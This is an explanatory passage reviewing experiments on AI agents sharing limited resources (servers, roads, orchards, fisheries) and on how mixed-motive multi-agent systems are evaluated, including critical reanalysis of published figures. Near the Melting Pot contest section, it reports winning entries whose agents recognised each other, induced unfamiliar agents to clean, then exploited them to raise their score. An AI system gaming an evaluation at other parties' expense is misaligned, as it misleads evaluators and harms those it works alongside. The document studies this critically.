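Correlation between agents' choices can make overload slightly less frequent but more severe. With four agents and a capacity of one, independent agents overload the system in 26.2% of rounds, while agents that all choose alike overload it in 25%, with all four asking at once each time.

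A probability below *C*/*N* is safer. If the four agents in the table each asked only a quarter of the time, overload would fall to about 5%, but average demand would be half the capacity.

### Do larger models overload a system more often?

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language models play this game for 30 to 100 rounds. They told each model the values of *N* and *C* and showed it the demand in recent rounds. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three developers did so in 53.8%. Both rates were higher than the baseline of 31.25%.

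The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. They report no confidence intervals for the two figures, and their 43 runs differed in several ways at once, including the personality the prompt gave each agent. Among groups of three large models with a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25% when the prompt made every agent cautious to 89% when it made every agent optimistic. A slightly different mix of personalities could therefore produce the whole gap of 19 percentage points.

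Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models reason more alike, so their requests coincide. But correlation can't be the whole explanation. An overload takes at least three requests, so a group that overloads in 72.5% of rounds must average at least 2.175 requests per round (0.725 × 3), which is above the capacity of two. The large models therefore requested capacity too often, however their requests were spread across rounds. Four independent agents would overload the system as often as the large models if each requested capacity in 74% of rounds, and as often as the smaller models if each did so in 64%.

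The scoring rule may have encouraged them. An agent scores +1 if it asks when there is room or stays away during an overload, and −1 otherwise, so it loses a point for holding back when it could have been served. At this game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, each of the four agents asks with a probability of about 0.65, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that rate. Mori and Johnson's prompt called overload a "bad outcome" but told each agent to maximise its own score. The baseline of 31.25% does not correspond to that goal.

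Some of the published figures also conflict. In the experiments with four large models, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to a cluster of 42 whose members took part in an overload in about 21% of rounds on average. But overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds in those experiments, so the cluster's average should be at least 24%, even if its other 23 agents never took part in one. The 21% and 72.5% figures may come from different sets of runs.

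### Seven small models and an unknown capacity

A month later, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reported a larger experiment with much smaller models. Seven agents competed for a capacity of between one and six units, at five levels of what he calls sophistication:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ask independently with probability *C*/*N* |
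| 2 | Identical models that adapt |
| 3 | Different models that don't adapt |
| 4 | Different models that adapt |
| 5 | Different models that adapt and form groups |

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically and ran the other three 20 times each at every capacity, for 500 rounds. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 had the least overload. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload. The crossover stayed near *C*/*N* = 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that this ratio determines whether sophistication helps or hurts.

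The design supports a narrower conclusion. At level 1, the experimenter gives each agent the probability *C*/*N*, which already contains the answer to how much the group should ask for. The more sophisticated agents don't know *C*. Each one's language model reads recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. A separate program uses *C* to turn this prediction into *x*, the forecast chance that demand will fit within capacity. The agent then asks with probability

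$$p\,x+(1-p)(1-x)$$

where *p* is its disposition. An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. At levels 4 and 5, the seven dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, so they average one half. If all the models made the same forecast, the average probability of asking would be one half too, whatever the forecast or the capacity. Expected demand would always be 3.5.

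Seven agents that ignored the game and flipped fair coins would have the same expected demand. The table compares them with level 1.

| Capacity | Overload when each asks with probability *C*/7 | Overload when each flips a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| 3 | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35.9% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 0.8% |

The coins produce the same crossover, between capacities of three and four. At a capacity of one they overload the system 93.8% of the time, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured at level 5. His main pattern therefore mostly reflects how well demand matches capacity, and it can arise without intelligence. The near absence of overload at high capacity is also a limited achievement, because an average demand of 3.5 leaves much of a capacity of six idle.

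The experiment provides some evidence about grouping. When capacity was scarce, level 5 had less overload than level 4. Its agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over, so no more than three tended to move together.

The models had at most 410 million parameters, and none of them changed during the experiment. Johnson chose this size deliberately because, he argues, small devices such as cars and medical monitors will run models about this large. For larger models he relies on the work with Mori. "Reinforcement learning" at level 4 meant small random adjustments to *p*.

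His most striking result is that some level 5 agents won 84.2% of the time at a capacity of one, while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Staying away during an overload counts as a win. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at least 76 of those 84 percentage points come from rounds in which the winner got nothing. An agent that never requested the resource would have won every overloaded round.

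### One warning for fifty drivers

Studies from autumn 2026 test more capable models and give better evidence about similarity. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini each chose between two identical roads every day. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone. Each agent saw its own recent journeys, and the researchers varied the message sent to all the agents.

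| Daily message | Median travel time over ten runs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost everyone switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | About 70% took the road that had been emptier |
| The name of the emptier road | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers might switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96% crowded onto one road |

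Drivers who chose by coin flip would have averaged 60.8 minutes. With the warning, the agents avoided the emptier road because they expected others to take it, so it stayed empty. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of an extended test, even though an agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes if it had been the only one to switch.

Let *f* be the share of drivers who take the road that was emptier the day before. Average travel time is then

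$$60+160\left[\left(\bar f-\tfrac12\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f)\right]$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of *f* over time. Without a message, $\bar f$ was 0.96, because everyone chased yesterday's empty road. With the warning, it was 0.04. Both are equally far from one half and cost about 34 extra minutes, although one group was constantly moving and the other hardly moved at all.

Warning only some of the drivers worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the unwarned drivers saw yesterday's times, the median time was 71 minutes when nobody was warned, 65 when five were warned and 95 when all 20 were. A few drivers who avoided the emptier road offset the many who rushed to it.

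The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which avoided the emptier road somewhat even without it. The prompts also asked every agent to consider how others might react, which could have encouraged this second-guessing.

Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split and averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Unlike the GPT agents, the people varied in their habits. Some usually took the emptier road and others usually avoided it, so these tendencies roughly cancelled out.

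### Good news that everyone acts on

Warnings can be wrong, but in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents crowded together even though their shared information was correct. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down.

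In the key test, nine agents had one round left. Server A could run six jobs and server B two, and the agents saw a record showing that A was working again. Four models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent all or nearly all their requests to A, so they completed about six of a possible eight jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed 4.9. If each agent had chosen A independently with a probability of 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

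An agent that joined eight others at A had a six in nine chance of being served, but it would certainly have been served at B. Telling Luna and Haiku agents how many competitors they had did not solve the problem. The record was often useful, and it raised Sol's completed jobs from 2.1 to 6.0, but agents could only learn from it where capacity was, not which of them should use it.

The researchers tested whether similarity caused the loss by adding a random number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. All nine agents saw the same number in some groups, while each agent saw a different number in others. Pooled across groups, the prompts were the same in both conditions.

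| Model | Jobs completed, same number | Jobs completed, different numbers | Requests to A, same number | Requests to A, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.12 | 7.25 | 160 of 216 | 158 of 216 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.50 | 7.25 | 142 of 216 | 144 of 216 |

The agents in both conditions were equally capable and chose each server about as often overall. Only the mix within each group changed, so similarity must account for the difference. The method doesn't work for every model. Haiku agents all chose A whatever number they saw, and spread out only when the prompt gave them an explicit rule.

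Crowding also costs nothing if there is enough room or time. With *n* jobs left, *h* rounds to go and capacities of *a* and *b*, sending every request to A wastes

$$\min\{n,\,h(a+b)\}-\min\{n,\,ha\}$$

jobs. In the main test this is 8 − 6, or two. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with two rounds instead of one, it is zero, and Haiku's results matched the formula exactly.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) also reports that language models coordinate extremely well on similar actions but do worse than people at staying different when that pays. More capable models may do better. When Sinishaw and colleagues tested pairs of copies of the same model in games that reward different choices, several small models scored close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on a scale where 1 is the best joint result. That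 result covers only pairs. Yao and colleagues found that models tended to cooperate in a game about sharing network capacity when the prompt covered several rounds.

### One agent per user

The drivers and jobs in these experiments all had the same kind of goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person with different needs. It compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments.

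| Environment | Measure | Claude Opus 5 team | Claude Opus 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a budget for AI use | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers sharing machines that test code before a release | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent patients booking into a full clinic | Patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

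In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. Coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

These agents could message one another. Without messages, Opus 5 teams that shared a budget fell to 7% of the achievable value. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%) in the matched runs, perhaps because they still shared patients' notes.

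Much of the loss came from agents doing nothing rather than from overload. As teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The budget was a fixed pool for the night, so it was more like a stock that never regrows than capacity that renews.

A coordinator differs from a team in having all the users' goals and all their information. The clinic experiment partly separates the effects of these two differences. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, the GPT-5.6-sol team scored 92.8%, close to its coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, some from relatives, the team fell to 56.9% and the coordinator only to 92.6%, so most of that model's gap came from scattered information. Opus 5 teams trailed their coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both conditions, and often failed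 to book a patient even when one agent had all the facts.

Better procedures removed much of the gap without merging the agents. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3% when instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. Among the personal assistants, requests often reached an agent only after it had placed the order. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the change.

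### Competence, similarity and divided goals

The drivers who ignored a 69-minute saving were not competent in the sense used so far. A driver who switched would also have eased traffic on the crowded road. With congestion, unlike in the orchard, a better individual choice can help the group, as long as the others don't all make it at once.

More reasoning did not reliably produce that result when Ezaki and colleagues repeated the road experiment with different reasoning settings. Under the warning, GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning and 70 to 75 with it. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, whose groups never got stuck on one road without it but always did at the default reasoning setting, even when the message contained no warning. This is better evidence about competence than Mori and Johnson's comparison of model sizes, because the model and the game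 stayed the same.

The server experiment with random numbers is the clearest evidence that similarity alone can cause a loss. The effect of divided goals is harder to isolate because Paliskara and colleagues' teams all had scattered information and late messages as well. Those teams also improved a great deal while still serving separate users.

Individual results can look good in any of these cases. When five people shared the roads with fifteen warned GPT agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, the agents 80 and the whole group 71, whereas an even split would have averaged 60. From their own journey times, the people could not have seen that the group was doing worse than an even split.

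## How should learning systems with mixed motives be evaluated?

A return recorded during training reflects both an agent's own progress and changes in the other agents and the resource. Researchers can separate these effects afterwards by saving copies of the agents, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and testing any saved agent in a group and an orchard of their choosing. Perolat and colleagues reported no such test.

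### Testing one agent at a time

Suppose researchers have saved all twelve apple pickers every 100 episodes. Each test below holds fixed something that changed during training.

| Test | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put one later agent among eleven early ones | The agent's own progress, with its partners frozen | The result may depend on which partners the researchers choose |
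| Put one early agent among eleven later ones | Whether the later agents' skill still pays in a crowd that has it too | The early agent has never met such quick rivals |
| Replace every apple as soon as an agent picks it | Picking speed, with the stock fixed | Agents no longer have any reason to hold back |
| Run one agent alone in a small orchard | Whether it preserves the stock when nobody competes for it | An agent trained in a crowd has never been alone |

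In the twelve-boat fishery, a boat that improved alone caught more, but every boat caught less when the whole fleet improved. Scoring one boat while the others' policies are frozen would show the first effect, and a training curve would show the second.

Every test should use the same share of random moves, because that share fell during training in the 2017 experiment. Researchers should calculate both the discounted and undiscounted returns, since one can rise while the other falls.

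The lone-agent test needs a map small enough for one agent to take every apple. On a larger map, even a reckless agent would pass, because it couldn't take them all. If an agent leaves apples on the small map when alone but takes them all when other agents are present, it is probably responding to its rivals. If it also takes them all when alone, it has learned to rush whether or not it has rivals.

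Computing time is a minor obstacle. Testing twenty checkpoints with twenty sets of partners makes 400 combinations, and thirty episodes of each, at 1,000 steps per episode, come to 12 million steps. The version of the apple game by Guo and colleagues runs about 790,000 steps per second when 4,096 copies play random moves in parallel. At that speed, simulating the game would take about 15 seconds, although running the agents' networks would add to that.

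Language models don't learn during a test, but an older model can stand in for an early checkpoint. Researchers could replace one of five older agents with a newer model, then replace all five. The first result shows the effect of upgrading one agent, and the difference between the two results shows the effect of upgrading the other four.

### Watching the whole group

None of these tests measures the state in which a group leaves its resource, so researchers should also log the stock at every step. This takes almost no extra effort in a simulation. They can't safely infer the stock from the harvest, because catch rates can stay high while the stock falls, as happens in hyperstable fisheries.

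However, leaving many apples unpicked does not by itself mean that agents have succeeded. Guo and colleagues trained some agents with a penalty that shrank as the others' rewards grew relative to their own. On the open map, these agents left about 38 apples and earned a return of 255, while agents that received the group's total reward left 24 apples and earned 420. The penalized agents sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could have them.

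Counting helpful actions has the same weakness. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, Guo and colleagues counted the tiles that agents cleaned. Agents trained with two different methods cleaned almost the same number, 107 and 110, but one method led to a return of 1,780 and the other to 970.

Publishing each agent's return also takes no extra work, and it shows when one agent takes most of the harvest. Testing different levels of abundance takes more computation, because the agents usually have to learn again each time. Pretorius and colleagues trained seven algorithms at seven rates of regrowth to control their shared water plant, which requires 49 training runs before any repeats.

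Four controllers with their valves open drew 0.1 units of water per step. When the plant gained 0.1 units per step, every valve could stay open. When it gained 0.03, the controllers had to keep their valves closed about 70% of the time to make the water last. They generally closed their valves more as water became scarcer. But at the lowest rate, three of the algorithms that exchanged no messages showed markedly less restraint than at the next rate up, 0.042. Someone who had tested only the higher rates would have expected restraint to keep increasing.

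Evaluations should also vary the number of agents, since total reward in the study by Willis and colleagues stayed high with four agents and collapsed with five. Removing agents from a trained group takes little compute, but it shows only how policies learned in a large group perform in a small one. Researchers have to train a small group to find out what its agents would learn.

### What to compare a return with

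Whether a return of 200 is good depends on what random play and the best possible group would earn. It is excellent if those figures are 20 and 210, and poor if they are 150 and 1,000. Random play is the easiest comparison to run, and it showed how severe the 2017 collapse was. When capacity renews every round, the equivalent of random play is a group whose members each ask for capacity with probability *C*/*N*.

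The best joint outcome is much harder to find. A single coordinator controlling all twelve apple pickers would have to choose among 8^12, or about 69 billion, combinations of actions at every step. Researchers therefore often train the agents on a shared reward and treat the result as the best outcome.

That result can be far too low. The Clean Up group trained on a fully shared reward had a return of 970, while the group whose agents valued each other's rewards half as much as their own reached 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent that receives everyone's rewards has more trouble learning which of its own actions helped. It may also learn to do little, because it is rewarded for the others' work. The safest benchmark is the best result from any method, including a single agent working alone, and researchers should present it as a lower limit on what is possible.

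### Would one agent gain by behaving differently?

A group can fall short of the best outcome because its agents have learned badly, or because each of them does better by acting against the group. Empirical game-theoretic analysis helps to distinguish these cases. Researchers treat each trained policy as a single move in a simpler game, then estimate the payoffs by simulation.

Perolat and colleagues compared policies that used the time-out beam with policies that did not. They formed groups of twelve with different numbers of each, let them play, and averaged the returns of users and non-users separately. A plot of these averages against the number of non-users is a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Twelve agents with two kinds of policy can form only 13 mixtures. With three kinds there are 91, and with five there are 1,820, so the method soon requires a lot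 of computation.

After 3,000 episodes of training, beam users earned more than non-users in every mixture, so Perolat and colleagues concluded that using the beam was always individually better. The Nash equilibrium is therefore for all twelve agents to use the beam, although the group's average return was highest when seven did not. Better learning would not move selfish agents from the equilibrium to that mixture.

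Their diagrams also show that the game changed as the agents learned, although its rules stayed the same. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that gave up the beam lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five non-users, each additional non-user raised the returns of the remaining beam users and lowered those of the other non-users.

Readers of such a diagram need to check what the horizontal axis counts. Suppose users average 50 apples and non-users 45 in a group with six non-users. If one non-user starts using the beam, five non-users remain. If users in that new group average only 44 apples, the agent loses by switching, even though users average more than non-users.

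Perolat and colleagues describe their axis in two slightly inconsistent ways, and Pretorius and colleagues interpret it as the total number of non-users. If that interpretation is right, the claim that using the beam was always better holds only if the gap between the curves is larger than the effect of one agent's switch. This is plausible in a group of twelve, but the curves alone are not enough to show it.

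Pretorius and colleagues avoid this problem in their own definition of a social dilemma. Let $R_c(n)$ and $R_d(n)$ be the average returns of cooperators and defectors when *n* agents cooperate. An agent is tempted to defect if

$$R_d(n-1)>R_c(n)$$

which compares the group before the switch with the group after it. For a dilemma, this has to hold at some level of cooperation. Full cooperation must also be better for an agent than full defection, and better than cooperating alone among defectors.

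The labels are another source of error. Pretorius and colleagues called a policy cooperative if it had kept its valve closed more than 35% of the time, and defecting if it had done so less than 25% of the time. They then tested mixtures for 100 steps, with regrowth of 0.055. The plant starts with 0.5 units, and four controllers that closed their valves exactly 35% of the time in that test would draw 0.065 per step and empty it after 50 steps. Policies labelled cooperative are more restrained than those labelled defecting, but they may still deplete the resource.

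For the apple game, Guo and colleagues trained cooperators with a shared reward and defectors with individual rewards. On the open map, a single defector severely reduced the others' returns by taking the last apples in the patches they had spared. On a map with two rooms, more than one defector was needed to do this, because a defector that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other. On both maps, an agent did best by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but by defecting if some of them defected.

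These conclusions apply only to the two policies compared. An agent that kept learning might find a third policy that is better than both.

### Skills that the reward does not show

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) encountered a related problem in a game with no shared resource. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, they trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned 1 if no seeker saw any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite reward.

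The agents went through six strategies. After about 25 million episodes of chasing, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later used ramps to climb in, so the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them. After 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

The reward reflected this progress poorly because one team's gain was the other's loss. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues also considered Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A rising rating shows that agents beat their earlier versions, but not whether they have learned something new or improved an old skill.

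Baker and colleagues therefore trained the agents further on each of five tasks, such as remembering where boxes had gone, locking boxes in a hidden order and building a shelter around an object. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had earlier been trained to explore.

Experience of hide-and-seek helped slightly on three of the five tasks. Although hiders build shelters in the game, agents with this experience learned shelter building slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, and reached the same final result. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. A good result on such a transfer test is therefore better evidence than a bad one, because agents can fail it and still be skilled at what they were trained to do.

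The apple game would allow a simpler transfer test. Researchers could scatter fifty apples that never regrow in an unfamiliar maze and time how long one agent takes to collect them. This would measure how well the agent finds its way, without rivals or regrowth affecting the result. However, researchers would have to design a separate test for every skill.

### Melting Pot and its average score

The best-known test suite for mixed-motive learning agents pairs them with partners whose policies are fixed during testing. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) motivate the suite with the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so the cars have to cope with both.

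Agents may practise in a game for as long as their developers like, but they first meet their test partners in the test itself. The 2021 version has more than 80 test scenarios in 21 games, including three versions of the apple commons. Leibo and colleagues built three kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | Who takes part | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | A minority of tested agents among unfamiliar ones | Whether an agent can fit in with others' habits |
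| Resident | A majority of tested agents with a few unfamiliar ones | Whether a group's cooperation survives newcomers |
| Universalization | Copies of one tested policy in every place | What happens if everyone behaves that way |

Testing a single agent as a visitor comes closest to the frozen-partner test. When several tested agents play together, each agent's return again depends on what the others do. Universalization, where every player uses a copy of the same policy, is the most direct check for depletion, because a policy that harvests well beside cautious, unfamiliar agents may exhaust the shared resource when all its neighbours are copies.

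The main score is the average return of the tested agents. Leibo and colleagues chose it because it is rigorous, easy to interpret and useful for comparing algorithms. It also partly reflects depletion, since agents that strip an orchard early lower their own score for the rest of the episode. For practical uses, they recommend also measuring the effect on the unfamiliar agents.

They trained three algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that maximised the group's average reward. The prosocial agents scored lower overall, partly because selfish strangers could exploit them, but strangers earned more on average when they met prosocial agents. The main score leaves out that benefit, so a system that helps others can rank below a selfish one.

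Leibo and colleagues scaled the scores using random agents as a rough lower limit and "exploiters", which train directly on the test scenario to maximise their own return, as a rough upper limit. In the open apple commons and in Clean Up, exploiters sometimes scored worse than the agents under test, because selfish learning fails in games that require cooperation. Exploiters are therefore least reliable as an upper limit in the games most relevant to depletion.

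The 2023 Melting Pot contest increased the incentive to optimise for the score. *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' paper, reports that more than 100 teams took part and that several entries beat the established baselines. The contest used four games, which did not include the apple commons. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning entry as a set of hand-written rules for each game. In Clean Up, for instance, the agents lined up at the western wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners.

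The same appendix describes a Clean Up scenario in which unfamiliar agents start cleaning if one tested agent does. The tested agents lined up to recognise each other, got the strangers to start cleaning, then switched to eating apples. This raises the tested agents' average return, but few people would call it cooperation. The organisers checked their ranking with an average that discards the best and worst quarters of the episodes, and the order stayed the same. That check shows that a few lucky episodes don't explain the ranking, but it can't detect scores gained at the strangers' expense.

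Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to identify the abilities behind the contest scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. A statistical model used these labels and the scores to estimate how well each entry met seven of the requirements. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention-following than higher-scoring ones. The leading entries stood out for their "base chance", which is meant to capture success where none of these abilities is needed.

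Tešić and colleagues suggest that some leading teams may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought little advantage. Their model makes part of this result almost inevitable. It predicts a score by multiplying seven factors, one for each possible requirement, and uses the base chance as the factor for any requirement a scenario lacks. For a scenario with no requirements, the predicted score is 0.48 if the base chance is 0.9, and 0.70 if it is 0.95. Because most scenarios have few of the seven requirements, entries that score well overall will tend to get a high base chance. The hand-written rules and the lines of agents in Clean Up are more direct evidence against the score.

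*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) extended the original suite with scenarios in which agents have different roles. *SocialJax* (Guo and colleagues) cut the time needed to train for a billion steps on a simple game to about three hours, compared with 150 hours or more using common tools for Melting Pot. This speed lets far more groups repeat runs and vary conditions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest that also tests agents in unfamiliar social situations, but through conversation in a simulated world.

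### The pull towards a single score

Researchers who measure several things often end up combining them. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim, the shared-lake test, with prompts that described relations between the agents as friendly or hostile. They had four models, three kinds of relation and many mixtures of friendly and hostile pairs to compare, so they combined GovSim's five measures into one score:

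$$S=\tfrac{2}{8}\,(\text{survival time}+\text{survival rate}+\text{restraint})+\tfrac{1}{8}\,(\text{catch}+\text{equality})$$

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and restraint is one minus over-usage. The table shows the printed formula's results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four invented groups of five agents. The largest possible catch is 120 tons per agent.

| Invented group | Average catch per agent | Equality | *S* |
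|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the full sustainable harvest in equal shares | 120 | 1 | 100 |
| The same, but one agent takes everything | 120 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Takes a tenth of the sustainable harvest in equal shares | 12 | 1 | 89 |
| Empties the lake in the first month in equal shares | 20 | 1 | 42 |

A group that leaves four agents with nothing and a group that barely fishes score almost the same. Which group ranks higher also depends on the weights. If survival rate counted for one eighth and equality for two eighths, the group that barely fishes would lead by 89 to 80.

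The group that ruins the lake at once scores 42 points mainly because GovSim's flawed over-usage formula gives it full marks for restraint. Shen and colleagues report differences of up to 82 points between friendly and hostile groups, so the worst groups must have scored 18 or less. Their calculation may therefore differ from the printed formula, as with the original GovSim figures, and nobody could discover this from *S* alone.

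Even so, *S* is adequate for their main comparison. Catch and equality together account for only 25 points, so a difference of 82 must include a large difference in survival or restraint, whatever the exact weights. In 10 of 12 comparisons between all-friendly and all-hostile groups of three, the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero. Shen and colleagues also report the five measures separately and recommend judging an intervention by the main measure for the task.

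A single score is also reasonable when all the agents share one goal, or when a contest needs a winner and its organisers publish the scoring rule in advance. It is hardest to defend when small differences decide the ranking and the people affected would choose different weights. A minimum requirement is often clearer than a weight. Evaluators could discard every system that lets the stock fall below a set level or leaves any user without a basic share, then compare the returns of the rest.

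### Diagnosing a twelve-agent commons

The group's return, the remaining stock and the frozen-partner score are most useful together. Suppose researchers follow twelve apple-picking agents through training. For each episode, they record the average return and the number of apples left at the end. They also regularly test one current agent with eleven frozen early ones in a full orchard.

| Group's return | Stock | Score among early partners | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
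|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Holds | Rises | Agents harvest better without depleting the orchard | Slower regrowth and more agents |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | Agents harvest better but are drawing down the stock, perhaps only a surplus | Longer episodes |
| Falls | Falls | Rises | Each agent's improvement harms the others through depletion | Training with a shared reward |
| Falls | Holds | Rises | Agents lose time to conflict or crowding | Time-outs and movement |
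| Rises | Holds | Falls | Agents have learned restraint or habits that work only with each other | Unfamiliar partners |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Agents have adapted to each other while drawing down the stock | Unfamiliar partners and longer episodes |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Agents waste the stock, or regrowth has slowed | Early agents in the current orchard |
| Falls | Holds | Falls | Training has failed, or agents hold back too much | One agent alone |

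In the 2017 collapse, both the return and the stock fell. A frozen-partner test would have shown whether it belonged in the third row or the seventh. Suppose the average return had dropped from 100 apples to 45, and an agent from the collapsed group earned 160 among eleven beginners. This would be strong evidence that each agent had become more competent but was earning less because the others had too. If the agent earned only 70 among beginners, the researchers would have to look for another cause, such as a fault in training.

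Researchers need several training runs to know whether a pattern is typical, because checkpoints from one run share the same history and are not independent experiments. A falling stock is also hard to judge without a model of how it regrows, because the first part of a decline can raise the yield, as it did in the twelve-boat fishery.

These tests are easy to run in a simulated orchard because it can be refilled at will. The operators of a real fishery or water system can't restore the stock to find out whether last year's fleet would have done better with it. They can run such tests only in a simulation, and if the simulated resource regrows faster than the real one, a learning system that depletes the real resource would look safe.
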